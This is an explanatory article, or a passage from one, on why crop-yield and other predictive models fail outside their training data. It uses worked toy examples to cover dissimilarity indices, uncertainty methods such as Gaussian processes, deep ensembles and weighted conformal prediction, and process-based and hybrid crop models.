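If each farm is its own fold, the six values range from 0.38 to 0.97. None is an outlier, so the threshold is 0.97. Places with an index of 0.97 or less make up the area of applicability.

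| New place | Temperature (°C) | Rainfall (mm) | Nearest farm | Dissimilarity index | Inside the area? | MESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 700 | F | 0.34 | Yes | 33 |
| 2 | 18 | 400 | B | 0.62 | Yes | −50 |
| 3 | 25 | 700 | F | 1.37 | No | −67 |

Although Place 2 is drier than every training farm, it is still inside because rainfall has the smaller weight and the training farms are far apart. If the two weights were swapped, its index would be 1.04, above a threshold of 0.86, and it would be outside.

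Whether a place is classified as outside the training data can also depend on the software. *waywiser* (Mahoney, 2023) describes a separate implementation that uses the outlier limit itself as the threshold, about 1.08 in this example. It also rescales the data within each fold, which raises the threshold slightly. For places near the boundary, the numbers are more informative than a yes-or-no classification.

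### The test folds set the boundary

The toy crop from the earlier sections shows how much the threshold depends on how the developer cross-validates. The 200 training farms are spread evenly between 14 and 22 °C, about 0.04 °C apart. With random folds, each farm's nearest neighbour in another fold is almost always 0.04 °C away, so the area of applicability ends at 22.04 °C. If the developer instead withholds blocks 2 °C wide, some farms are up to 2 °C from the nearest farm in another block, and the area extends to 24 °C.

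Each boundary shows how far the accuracy test reached, not a limit of the crop, whose yield peaks at 25 °C. It should therefore be reported with the error from that test. Meyer and Pebesma demonstrate this with 500 simulated training points in 50 clusters and an outcome that ran from 0 to 1. Random cross-validation gave an RMSE of 0.019 and a small area of applicability, within which the true error was 0.022. Withholding whole clusters gave an RMSE of 0.036 and a much larger area, within which the true error was 0.046. Reporting the larger area with the smaller RMSE would mislead users.

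### How well does dissimilarity predict error?

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on simulated outcomes so that they would know the true value everywhere on the map. They created 81 of these outcomes across Europe from real climate data and sampled each at 25, 50, 75 and 100 random points, three times per sample size, which gave 972 prediction tasks. For each task, they trained a random forest on 19 climate inputs and compared its predictions with the true values at about 82,000 map cells.

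On average, the error inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error, while the error outside was considerably larger. In one task with 50 training points, the cross-validation RMSE was 0.08, and the true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. Across the whole map, the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The disagreement among the forest's trees did not match the pattern of errors.

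The index predicted error less well within the area. Meyer and Pebesma fitted a curve relating the index to cross-validation error and used it to estimate the error at each place. Across all the tasks, these estimates explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error.

One weakness is that the index depends on a single record, the nearest training farm. It can therefore be the same for a place with dozens of similar training farms as for a place with only one. To address this, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) count how many training records lie within the threshold distance of a new place in *Estimation of local training data point densities*. They compared this count with the dissimilarity index in two simulations, each with 100 training points. The table shows how well each measure predicted the true error inside the area of applicability.

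| Training points | R², dissimilarity index | R², number of similar records |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| In ten clusters | 0.40 | 0.71 |

These scores are for the average error over groups of places with similar values, and the error at any single place is harder to predict. The count is still useful, because places inside the area with few similar records had larger errors than cross-validation suggested, and places with many had smaller ones. On a real map of plant diversity in South America, the western Amazon had low dissimilarity but few similar records, so the index alone would have given users no reason to doubt the predictions there.

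Leaving out unfamiliar places also reduced the error. With randomly scattered points, excluding the 10% of the map outside the area of applicability lowered the RMSE from 0.10 to 0.044.

All these results come from favourable conditions. Fixed formulas generated the simulated outcomes from climate variables that the models had as inputs, so gaps in the training data were the main source of error. Both research teams acknowledge this and expect a weaker link where the inputs explain the outcome less well. The simulations also had no concept shift, which is common when a real crop model is used in another region.

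### Familiar inputs, wrong predictions

Pennartz and colleagues used ExDet before applying their whitebrush models across North and South America, each model to the other continent. They found no new combinations of climate inputs on either continent. Only 16% of the southern plant records were in places where an input fell outside its northern range. The northern model still classed the sites of 84% of the southern records as unsuitable.

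Unfamiliar climates can't explain most of these failures. Even if the northern model missed every record in an unfamiliar climate, it must also have missed at least 81% of those in familiar ones. The southern model missed 96% of the northern records, 64% of which were in places with colder extremes than anywhere in the southern region. By the same arithmetic, it missed at least 90% of the records in familiar climates.

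The two populations may have adapted to different conditions, or competitors and land use may differ between the continents. A "familiar" climate here is one that occurs somewhere in the training region, whether or not anyone recorded the plant growing in it. Novel climates were also a poor guide to failure for two of Matsui's three weeds.

A soybean model from Minnesota could fail in the same way in a tropical highland with matching weather and soil, because days are shorter there and its table doesn't include day length. Adding that column still wouldn't teach the model how day length affects the crop, but it would expose the difference. If midsummer days on the training farms last 15.2 to 16 hours, a highland with 12.5-hour days has a MESS value of about −340. A condition is therefore worth recording for the range check even if the model can't use it.

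### When an important input has no weight

Weighting inputs by importance prevents false alarms about inputs the model ignores, but it can also hide differences that matter in the new place. A good model trained in a valley where water never limits yield will give rainfall no importance. If rainfall has a weight of zero in the six-farm example, a place at 18 °C with 100 mm of rain gets a dissimilarity index of 0, as though it were identical to farms C and D. Unirrigated maize would almost certainly fail there. The unweighted range check gives the same place a MESS value of −150.

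The weights can be very uneven. In Garibay-Castro and colleagues' model, average temperature and its variation over the year supplied about 96% of the contribution, while four rainfall inputs together supplied less than 2%. The researchers warn that this does not make water unimportant to the plant, but with those shares as weights, a future climate with far less rain could look almost unchanged.

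A similar problem can affect neural networks that classify images. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022) describes a method that uses the values in a network's second-to-last layer to calculate the Mahalanobis distance from a new image to the average of each known class. A large distance to even the nearest class suggests that the image is unusual. But the network learned to produce those values in order to separate its training classes. If a feature of a new landscape never helped with that task, the values may not reflect it, and the distance can stay small.

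One remedy for crop models is to let agronomists choose the weights, an option Meyer and Pebesma suggest. An agronomist applying a model to a dry region would give water a high weight, regardless of its importance in the wet region. An unweighted range check alongside the index is even easier, and would have flagged the place with 100 mm of rain.

### Unfamiliar inputs, right predictions

A place far from the training data can still follow the relation that the model learned. In the toy crop, the farm at 34 °C is 12 °C from its nearest training farm, and the training farms are on average 2.67 °C apart, so the farm's dissimilarity index is 4.5. The index is the same for all five models fitted to that crop, because any weight cancels out when there is only one input. Yet the quadratic's prediction is exactly right, while the straight line's is 20 tonnes too high.

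In the preprint of *Predicting into unknown space*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) make the same point with a random forest whose error does not increase along with the index beyond the last training record. They still treat those predictions as highly uncertain, because nobody could have known in advance that the error would stay small.

The index can also change when the predictions don't. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm leaves a random forest's predictions essentially the same, because the trees depend only on the order of the values. But it changes the distances between farms, so it can move a place across the threshold.

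### What the result of a check justifies

If a place is outside the area of applicability, the model's accuracy in its source region is no longer evidence of its accuracy there. Meyer and Pebesma advise handling such predictions with care or leaving them off the map. Being outside the area doesn't show that a prediction is wrong or in which direction it might err. It is a good reason to collect data, but not to replace the prediction with another model's guess. Because the index needs only inputs and weights, researchers can estimate how much a proposed set of new farms would enlarge the area before they measure any harvests.

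A clean result means only that the training data include similar values of the recorded inputs, as judged by the chosen weights and threshold. Meyer and Pebesma call this a precondition for reliable predictions and say explicitly that it is not a guarantee. For a farm in another country, an agronomist still has to ask whether the seed, irrigation and pests are the same as in the source region. Only harvests from the new place can show whether the model's predictions hold there.

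## Can a model be made to report large uncertainty far from its data?

Yes, there are several ways to do it. But each relies on an assumption about what happens beyond the data, and that assumption largely determines how much uncertainty the model reports. The amount reported can change what a farmer does.

### What a margin of error is worth

Suppose a farmer is considering planting the toy crop where the season averages 34 °C. Planting breaks even at 5 tonnes per hectare. The true yield there is 3.5 tonnes, so planting would lose the equivalent of 1.5 tonnes per hectare, but nobody has grown the crop at that temperature.

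One model predicts 9 tonnes with a standard deviation of 0.25. The break-even yield is 16 standard deviations below the prediction, so the chance of a loss looks like zero. By this model's figures, no plausible result from a trial plot could change the decision, so a trial is worth nothing.

A second model predicts 5.7 tonnes with a standard deviation of 3. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of a loss is

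P(yield < 5) = Φ((5 − 5.7) / 3) = Φ(−0.23) = 0.41

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. Now imagine that the farmer could learn the yield in advance and plant only if it was above 5. The expected profit, in tonnes per hectare, would be

(μ − 5) Φ(d) + σ φ(d) = 0.7 × 0.59 + 3 × 0.39 = 1.58

Here μ is the prediction, σ its standard deviation, *d* = (μ − 5)/σ, and φ(*d*) the height of the bell curve at *d*. Planting without advance knowledge has an expected profit of 0.70 tonnes per hectare, so perfect advance knowledge is worth about 0.9 tonnes per hectare, or 88 tonnes on a 100-hectare farm. A trial whose result is typically off by a tonne would still be worth about 0.8 tonnes per hectare.

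Both models favour planting, on average, and both are wrong. But the second one gives the farmer a reason to run a trial first.

### Gaussian processes and the length scale

A Gaussian process calculates a variance with every prediction. For records without noise, the formula in Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, simplifies to

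variance = σ² (1 − **k**ᵀ **K**⁻¹ **k**)

Here σ is the standard deviation before the model is fitted to any records, **k** lists the new farm's similarity to each training farm, and **K** holds the similarities among the training farms. Far from the data, every entry in **k** is close to zero, so the standard deviation returns to σ. The formula doesn't contain the yields, so once σ and the length scale are fixed, the margin depends only on the farms' temperatures.

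What counts as far from the data depends on the length scale. The table gives the standard deviation at 34 °C for the toy crop with σ = 3 tonnes. The three farms are at 14, 18 and 22 °C, and the nine farms are one degree apart from 14 to 22 °C.

| Length scale | Similarity to the nearest farm | Standard deviation, three farms (t/ha) | Standard deviation, nine farms (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 0.0003 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
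| 12 °C | 0.61 | 1.45 | 0.03 |

With a length scale of 3 °C, the model reports its full prior uncertainty about the yield at 34 °C. With a length scale of 12 °C, it reports almost no uncertainty there, even with data from only nine farms.

There are no records from 34 °C to help choose between the two length scales. Software usually picks the length scale and σ that make the training yields most probable, which favours a long length scale for such a smooth curve. For the nine farms, the best σ is about 3.7 tonnes with the short length scale and 26 tonnes with the long one. With these values of σ, the yields are more than a trillion times as probable under the long length scale as under the short one. The long length scale then gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 tonnes at 34 °C.

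For the toy crop, this confidence happens to be justified, because the prediction is within 0.1 tonnes of the truth. But the second crop described earlier, whose yield falls more steeply after its peak, has the same records and yields only 0.3 tonnes at 34 °C. There, the model would miss by more than ten times its stated standard deviation. A modeller who wants more caution can impose the short length scale, but must base that choice on knowledge of the crop, since the records favour the long one.

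### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starts. Its total variance is the average noise variance that the members predict plus the variance between their predictions. The second term is the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Because ReLU networks extrapolate in nearly straight lines, their disagreement grows roughly in proportion to distance from the data. The rate depends on how much their slopes differ at the edge of the data. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of the five networks' predictions was 0.7 tonnes at 34 °C, 12 degrees past the warmest farm, so it grew by about 0.06 tonnes per degree. At that rate, it would reach 3 tonnes about 50 degrees past the warmest farm.

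In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) attribute the differences between retrained networks to two sources, random choices during training and chance in which records were collected. An ensemble captures only the variation from the random choices. This was the larger source in their classification experiments, and they give that as the reason ensembles work well. Their theory assumes that the family of models contains the true relation. That assumption fails in practice for the toy crop past its peak, since none of the trained networks' curves bends downwards.

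The same condition applies to Bayesian methods in general. In their review *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, Simeone and Romano (2025) explain that disagreement between plausible models is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the modeller has specified the prior and the likelihood well. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still call deep ensembles the gold standard in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, but their survey mostly concerns classification, where the task is often to recognise an unfamiliar input, not to give a yield prediction an accurate error margin.

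Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. The spread of its predictions depends partly on the share of units switched off, and Grogan and colleagues note that there is no firm rule for choosing that share.

Grogan and colleagues compared these methods on a formula from fluid dynamics. It takes two inputs, the rates at which a turbulent fluid stretches and rotates, and returns three coefficients that engineers use in simulations. Because the formula is known, they could calculate the true answer for any input. They trained each model on one part of the input space and tested it on the rest, then swapped the two parts. They scored the models with a measure that penalizes an error more when the stated uncertainty is small.

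An ensemble of 40 networks had the best score both times, and dropout had by far the worst. The paper gives the dropout rate as only 0.1%, so the sampled networks may have been nearly identical, and the comparison is a weak test of dropout at more usual rates. The ensemble was also overconfident, particularly at the border of its training data.

### Capping a classifier's confidence

The theorem of Hein and colleagues, that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 far from its data, applies to a network whose weights each have a single fixed value. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the fixed weights in the last layer with a bell-curve distribution around their trained values. For two classes, averaging over this distribution gives approximately

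confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)),  z = m / √(1 + (π/8) v)

where *m* is the usual gap between the scores and *v* is its variance. Far from the data, *m* and √*v* both grow in proportion to distance, so *z* levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence then stays below a limit that is less than 1.

The limit can still be high. Suppose the toy classifier for good harvests has a score gap of *w*(*T* − 17) instead of *T* − 17, where *T* is the temperature and the weight *w* has a mean of 1.

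| Standard deviation of *w* | Confidence at 22 °C (correct) | Confidence at 34 °C (wrong) | Limit far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.99999996 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The classifier is still slightly more confident about the 34 °C farm than about the warmest training farm. It still predicts a good harvest there, because this approximation never changes which class the classifier predicts. Kristiadi and colleagues count that as an advantage, since the approximation can't reduce accuracy on familiar data. A wider distribution lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence where the classifier is right. More training records usually narrow the distribution, which raises the limit back towards 1.

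Another approach is to add a class for "none of these", as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) do in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. The score of each ordinary class is a weighted sum of the values in the network's last hidden layer. The score of the extra class is a weighted sum of the squares of those values, with only positive weights. Squares eventually outgrow the values, so in ReLU networks the extra class has the highest score if the input moves far enough in almost any direction.

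The theorem doesn't specify how far from the data is far enough. Suppose the toy classifier's score for a good harvest is *h* = *T* − 17 and the extra class's score is *ah*² − 3. The guarantee covers both *a* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.05. With *a* = 0.1, the extra class becomes the most probable class at about 29 °C and has a probability of 0.9999 at 34 °C. With *a* = 0.05, this happens only at about 40 °C, and the classifier is still 99.6% confident of a good harvest at 34 °C.

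Rashid and colleagues tested the method on images by setting each network's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then counting how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. When the unfamiliar images were noise scaled up 10,000-fold, ordinary networks accepted more than 99% and networks using the new method accepted none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles accepted 6% with the new method and 51% without it. A network with a plain "none" class, without the squares, also accepted about 6%, so the improvement on realistic images probably came from the 300,000 example images that both methods used to train the extra class.

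A crop-mapping team would need its own examples of landscapes the model should reject, and these would have to resemble those it will be applied to. The method also doesn't give a margin of error for a yield estimate.

### Conformal prediction and the need for overlap

Conformal prediction sets a margin from a model's errors on *n* withheld calibration records. Suppose the new farm is exchangeable with the farms in those records, which means that any ordering of the *n* + 1 farms is equally probable. The new farm's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 errors. If the margin is the calibration error with rank 0.95(*n* + 1), rounded up and counting from the smallest, the prediction plus or minus this margin contains the true yield at least 95% of the time, even if the model has the wrong form.

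With 99 withheld farms from the toy crop, the margin for the straight line is about 0.7 tonnes. This margin gives the guaranteed coverage between 14 and 22 °C. At 34 °C, the margin is still 0.7 tonnes, but the line is wrong by 20 tonnes. The guarantee doesn't apply there because a farm that hot is not exchangeable with the others.

Weighted conformal prediction relaxes this requirement for covariate shift. Each calibration farm gets a weight

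w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

which is how much more common its conditions are in the target region than in the source. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, describe the reasoning as a weighted lottery. Imagine seeing all *n* + 1 farms without knowing which is the new one. The chance that it is farm *i* is that farm's weight divided by the total. Since nobody knows the new farm's error, the method has to allow for its being the largest of all. A 95% margin *q* must therefore satisfy

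Σ (weights of calibration farms with errors up to q) ≥ 0.95 × (Σ wᵢ + w_new)

The left side can never exceed Σ *wᵢ*. Putting that in its place and rearranging gives the condition for a finite margin:

w_new ≤ Σ wᵢ / 19

With equal weights, this requires at least 19 calibration farms. If the new farm's conditions never occur in the source region, *p_source* is zero and *w_new* is infinite. No number of source records can then meet the condition, and the interval runs from minus infinity to infinity, which amounts to making no prediction.

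Suppose that farms are spread evenly over the temperature ranges of the two valleys in the first section, 14 to 22 °C in the source valley and 18 to 28 °C in the target valley. Of 100 calibration farms, about 50 are in the overlap, and each has a weight of (1/10)/(1/8), or 0.8. The rest have a weight of zero, so the total is 40, and a nineteenth of that is 2.1. A new farm at 20 °C has a weight of 0.8, which is below 2.1, so it gets a finite interval. A farm at 25 °C gets an infinite interval because it is outside the source valley's range.

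Jonkers and Ziegel's version is less abrupt. It gives a range for the probability that the yield is below any chosen level. In the simplest case, where the weights are known, the range has width *w_new* / (Σ *wᵢ* + *w_new*). As the overlap disappears, the width approaches 1, and the farmer learns only that the chance of a loss is between 0 and 100%.

Like other reweighting methods, this one can't correct for concept shift, such as when irrigation goes unrecorded, so the interval can be wrong even when the weights look normal.

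### Twelve methods on seven datasets

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested most of these approaches together. None of its seven datasets involves crops, but the tasks are similar. In one, a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old has to predict the strength of older concrete, and in another, a model trained on a power station's coolest hours is tested on its hottest.

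The study compared three settings. In the in-distribution setting, the test records were a random sample of the source data. Under soft shift, the target data had more extreme conditions but usually still overlapped with the source. Under hard shift, five datasets required extrapolation beyond the training range of one input. In the other two, the inputs overlapped but their relation to the output changed, because jet engines developed a new type of fault in one and air-quality sensors went into their first winter in the other.

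The table gives average coverage for eight of the 12 methods, each with a target of 95%. Width is the average interval length as a share of the range of outcomes in the dataset.

| Method | Coverage in distribution | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
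| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary conformal, boosted trees | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Weighted conformal, boosted trees | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88, when it answers | 0.36, when it answers |

On test data from the training distribution, the four conformal methods' intervals contained at least 94.6% of the test points in every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a prediction each covered between 40% and 75% of the test points on average. On the five extrapolation datasets, their average coverage was 46%. The researchers found no consistent difference in the quality of the methods' intervals under hard shift, though seven datasets are too few to rule one out.

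The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, abstained on 85% of the points under hard shift and on 98% in the extrapolation datasets. On concrete, one of those datasets, it answered for 3% of the points, about eight in each run, and its intervals contained the true value for 67% of them. In theory it should have abstained on all of them, but it estimates its weights with a classifier that separates source inputs from target inputs, and such a classifier can give a finite weight to a region where the two don't overlap.

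Lawal and colleagues trace the failures to three mechanisms.

Tree-based models predict a constant value once an input moves beyond its training range. In one test, models learned to predict the heating needs of simulated buildings from designs with up to 25% glazing. At 40% glazing, a forest and a conformal tree model both predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre, the same as at 25%, but the true average was 25.4. The tree-based methods' prediction intervals contained the true value only 2% to 4% of the time. On a dataset about yachts at high speed, they never did. A conformal adjustment can't fix this because it sets its margin using data on which the trees were accurate.

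Gaussian processes get their coverage from wide intervals, and the kernel determines the width. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one kernel covered every target point with intervals twice as long as the full range of outcomes. Selecting the kernel using source data reduced coverage to 0.80 on the turbine data but raised it from 0.08 to 0.48 on the heating data.

Deep ensembles tend to give wider intervals where their errors are larger, but the intervals are too narrow overall. The median correlation between interval width and error size was 0.65, yet the intervals contained only 60% of the true values. Multiplying all the widths by a constant might fix this, but finding the constant would probably take measurements from the target region. The study didn't test whether source data would be enough.

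The researchers also tuned every method on source data, as a developer would have to before using it. When tuning improved a method's intervals on withheld source records, it tended to improve them on new source records too (a correlation of 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40). Under hard shift the correlation was 0.04, and the tuned version beat the default settings in 49% of cases. Tuning and calibration both fail here because the source records contain no errors from the region where the model is being applied.

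The jet-engine data have many rows per engine. When the researchers split the data by row, so that the same engine appeared in both the training and calibration sets, conformal coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, even without any shift. A developer with ten harvests from each farm should therefore keep all ten in the same set.

### Is a very wide interval useless?

An interval twice as wide as the range of possible outcomes contains the true value but gives an engineer no new information. A method that always returned infinite intervals would be equally uninformative, yet it would have perfect coverage. Lawal and colleagues therefore insist on reporting interval width and abstention alongside coverage.

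The planting decision suggests that a model can be useful even when it declines to predict. If the model abstains at 34 °C, an agronomist may know only that the crop yields between 0 and 12 tonnes anywhere. Treating every yield in that range as equally likely gives a 42% chance of a loss, and knowing the yield in advance would be worth about 1.0 tonne per hectare. These figures are close to those from the model with a standard deviation of 3, and they lead to the same decision to run a trial. The confident prediction of 9 tonnes instead leads the farmer to plant without a trial and lose 1.5 tonnes per hectare.

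Overstating uncertainty also does harm, though less in this example. If a farm will yield 9 tonnes, and the model correctly predicts 9 but gives a standard deviation of 3 instead of 0.25, a trial looks worth up to 0.13 tonnes per hectare, and the farmer may pay for one that isn't needed. The harm is much greater if a trial takes years, as with fruit trees, or if a lender refuses any project with an uncertain forecast.

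Weighted conformal prediction can also abstain under familiar conditions if it has too few calibration records, as it did on 31% of points in the yacht data with no shift. Under soft shift, Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights for six datasets, and using them raised abstention slightly, from 26% of points to 28%. A user who sees an infinite interval therefore needs to know whether the cause is a new climate or a small sample, because more source records would help only with the small sample.

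On balance, abstaining is better than giving a narrow interval that the data don't support, if someone can respond by running a trial, asking an agronomist or waiting. The farmer still has to decide whether to plant, so when the model abstains, a person has to make the judgement about 34 °C.

### Should uncertainty always grow with distance?

There is good reason to expect a model to report more uncertainty far from its data, because the further a prediction is from the records, the more the curves that fit those records can differ. The toy crop and the one whose yield falls more steeply have the same yield up to 25 °C, but their yields differ by 0.4 tonnes at 28 °C and by 3.2 tonnes at 34 °C.

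But errors do not always grow with distance from the training data. In one of Grogan and colleagues' two turbulence tests, the largest errors were not at the point furthest from the data. One likely reason is that the true coefficients are close to zero over much of the outer part of the map, which leaves less room for large errors. For every method except the deep ensemble, the stated uncertainty still increased with distance, so it was highest in the wrong place. Despite this flaw, the researchers judged the exact Gaussian process's uncertainty the best overall in that test.

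Crops have similar limits. The toy crop's yield reaches zero well below 45 °C, so an agronomist would be more certain of failure at 45 °C than of the exact harvest at 30 °C. The Gaussian process with a length scale of 3 °C has the same standard deviation, 3 tonnes, at 34 °C and 45 °C. Its uncertainty can't shrink again at 45 °C because its training records don't show that heat kills the crop.

A model can also report too little uncertainty when its inputs are within the training range. In the air-quality data that Lawal and colleagues used, at most 1.6% of the winter records were outside that range on any one input. But winter and the ageing of the sensors had changed how the readings related to the true values. Because the recorded inputs still resembled the training data, the intervals from the two Gaussian process methods did not widen to reflect this change. They contained only 71% to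 72% of the true values, the lowest coverage of all the methods.

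## What helps a model carry over to a new climate?

Even a model with accurate uncertainty estimates can't give the farmer at 34 °C a useful prediction. A better prediction needs something that the source records don't contain, which may be knowledge of how crops grow, a way of expressing the inputs that makes the two climates more alike, or measurements from the new climate.

### Simulating a crop day by day

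A process-based crop model simulates a field one day at a time, with equations for the main things that happen in it. Each simulated day goes roughly like this:

1. **Development.** The model adds the day's warmth to a running total. For maize, a day's heat units are the average of its highest and lowest temperatures minus a base of 8 °C, or zero if that is negative. The crop is ripe when the total reaches the requirement of its variety.
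2. **Light.** From the leaf area *L* per unit of ground, the model calculates the share of sunlight that the leaves catch, often as 1 − exp(−*kL*), with *k* a constant for the crop.
3. **Growth.** It converts the light into dry matter at a set rate, then lowers the result if the plants are too cold, too hot, or short of water or nutrients.
4. **Water.** It adds rain to the soil and subtracts evaporation, the plants' own use and drainage.

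Part of the dry matter at harvest is grain. *CROMES v1.0* (Folberth, Baklanov and colleagues, 2025) describes the heat-unit clock in step 1, which most global crop models use.

A hypothetical maize variety needs 1,400 heat units, adds an average of 180 kg of dry matter per hectare each day, and turns half of it into grain.

| Season's mean temperature | Heat units per day | Days to ripen | Grain (t/ha) |
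|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 10 | 140 | 12.6 |
| 22 °C | 14 | 100 | 9.0 |
| 28 °C | 20 | 70 | 6.3 |

Yield falls with warmth here because the crop ripens sooner and has fewer days in which to catch light. The model needs no harvests from hot farms to predict this fall. (The example keeps daily growth fixed. In a real cool season, extra warmth also speeds growth and helps the crop ripen before frost.)

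Some of these equations should hold anywhere. Plants can't take more water from the soil than it contains, and leaves can't catch more light than reaches them. Other equations are based on experiments in growth chambers and fields, which can cover a wider range of temperatures than any one farming region.

The parameters are less reliable in a new climate. Suppose a modeller adjusts the base temperature and heat requirement to match farms that average about 18 °C, where maize takes 140 days to mature. A base of 8 °C with 1,400 heat units fits, but so do 4 °C with 1,960 and 10 °C with 1,120. At 28 °C, these three versions predict 6.3, 7.4 and 5.6 tonnes. The modeller can't tell which is right from the cool farms' records, because temperatures there vary too little.

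That spread is much narrower than the spread among the five models of the toy crop. But the three versions also share omissions, such as heat damage to flowers, which most of the crop models that Schauberger and colleagues examined also left out.

Parameters are also specific to a crop variety. Folberth and colleagues give each place its own heat requirement, equal to the warmth that normally accumulates there between the reported planting and harvest dates. This accounts for farmers' choice of seed without yield measurements. The method still requires planting and harvest dates from the new place, and it describes the seed farmers plant there now, which may not be the seed someone wants to introduce.

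### How far do crop models disagree?

In 2013 Asseng and colleagues published a comparison of 27 wheat models as part of the Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP). Individual models could reproduce measured yields well when given enough local information. But their predictions for a warmer climate differed so much that the choice of crop model contributed more uncertainty than the choice of climate model, and the disagreement grew with warming.

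A later AgMIP comparison (Jägermeyr et al., 2021) suggests that the average of many models can also change a lot from one generation to the next. Under a high-emissions scenario, the new generation predicted that global maize productivity would be 24% lower by the end of the century, while the previous one had predicted a 1% rise. Warmer climate projections and revised crop models each account for part of the change.

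Building known mechanisms into a crop model does not guarantee accurate yield predictions. Sweet and colleagues note that current crop models differ widely in how they respond to weather, and that earlier studies found they underestimate the damage from extremes. Of the five maize forecasts compared earlier, LPJmL's had the largest overall error.

Process-based crop models do not necessarily give different answers from statistical ones. *Comparing estimates of climate change impacts from process-based and statistical crop models* (Lobell and Asseng, 2017) gathered cases where researchers had applied both approaches to the same crops and places. It found no systematic difference in the predicted effect of warming up to 2 °C, and little evidence about greater warming. *Economic impacts of climate change on agriculture* (Moore, 2017) found a similar result in a database of studies compiled for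 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The two kinds of model differed little in their response to warming once the comparison accounted for carbon dioxide, which process-based studies usually include and statistical ones often leave out.

This agreement is reassuring for modest warming, since many statistical models have records from years or counties that are two degrees warmer than average. It doesn't show that a model can transfer from a region at 18 °C to one at 28 °C, which is a much larger change.

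*On the Use of Statistical Models to Predict Crop Yield Responses* simulated maize yields at nearly 200 African sites with a process-based model, fitted statistical models to the simulated history, and tested whether these could predict the simulated effects of 2 °C of warming and of less rain. Models fitted to one site's history predicted the effect of warming less well than the effect of less rain. Models fitted to many sites together predicted the effect of warming better than single-site models did, probably because temperature varies far more between sites than between years at one site.

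Process-based and statistical models can also offset each other's errors. In *Comparing and combining process-based crop models and statistical models* (2017), a simple calibrated process model predicted yields on Corn Belt maize fields slightly better than the statistical model of Schlenker and Roberts. A combination of the two did significantly better than either alone.

### Learning only part of the process

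A hybrid model keeps some equations and learns the rest from data. In the maize example, a modeller could keep the heat-unit clock and the water balance but use a neural network to calculate daily growth. The network then doesn't have to learn from yields that maize ripens sooner in warmer weather.

But if that network takes temperature as an input and was trained only on cool farms, the hybrid reduces the extrapolation without removing it. The design works best when the learned part depends on things that vary over a similar range in both climates, such as soil wetness. An equation is safer for a response that levels off or reverses in the heat. In the plant-growth test by Reimers and colleagues, for example, most of the learned models missed the formula's limits, which a hybrid could have kept as equations.

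In *Hybrid modelling for crop carbon cycle*, Lin, Gelbrecht and colleagues (2025) built such a model from LPJmL by using neural networks to replace or supplement the parts of its carbon cycle that rest on empirical rules. Lin, Bathiany and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuralCrop* that the model's successor more accurately reproduced the ups and downs of wheat yields in Europe and maize yields in the US Corn Belt between 2000 and 2019, with the clearest gains in droughts. Under conditions absent from training, its projections remained robust, while those of purely learned models became much worse. It also ran more than 80 times faster on one graphics processor than a leading competitor did on 128 ordinary processor cores.

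Hybrids need this kind of evidence, but it comes from the model's developers, and nobody has harvests from late-century climates to check the projections against. Sweet and colleagues point out that hybrid models can perform worse if their constraints are badly specified. For example, the simple heat-unit equation has no upper limit, so it predicts that maize will develop twice as fast at 48 °C as at 28 °C. A network trained in a cool region would not learn to correct this error, because its training data would not include such high temperatures.

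### When the weather breaks a record

Weather forecasting allows a far larger test of physics-based models against learned ones, because forecasts can be checked against new weather every day. Physics-based models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Learned models predict the next state of the atmosphere using patterns in about 40 years of past weather, and they are now often more accurate on average.

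Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether that lead holds in unprecedented weather. For every land location and calendar month, they found the hottest, coldest and windiest values between 1979 and 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. They then collected every value from 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

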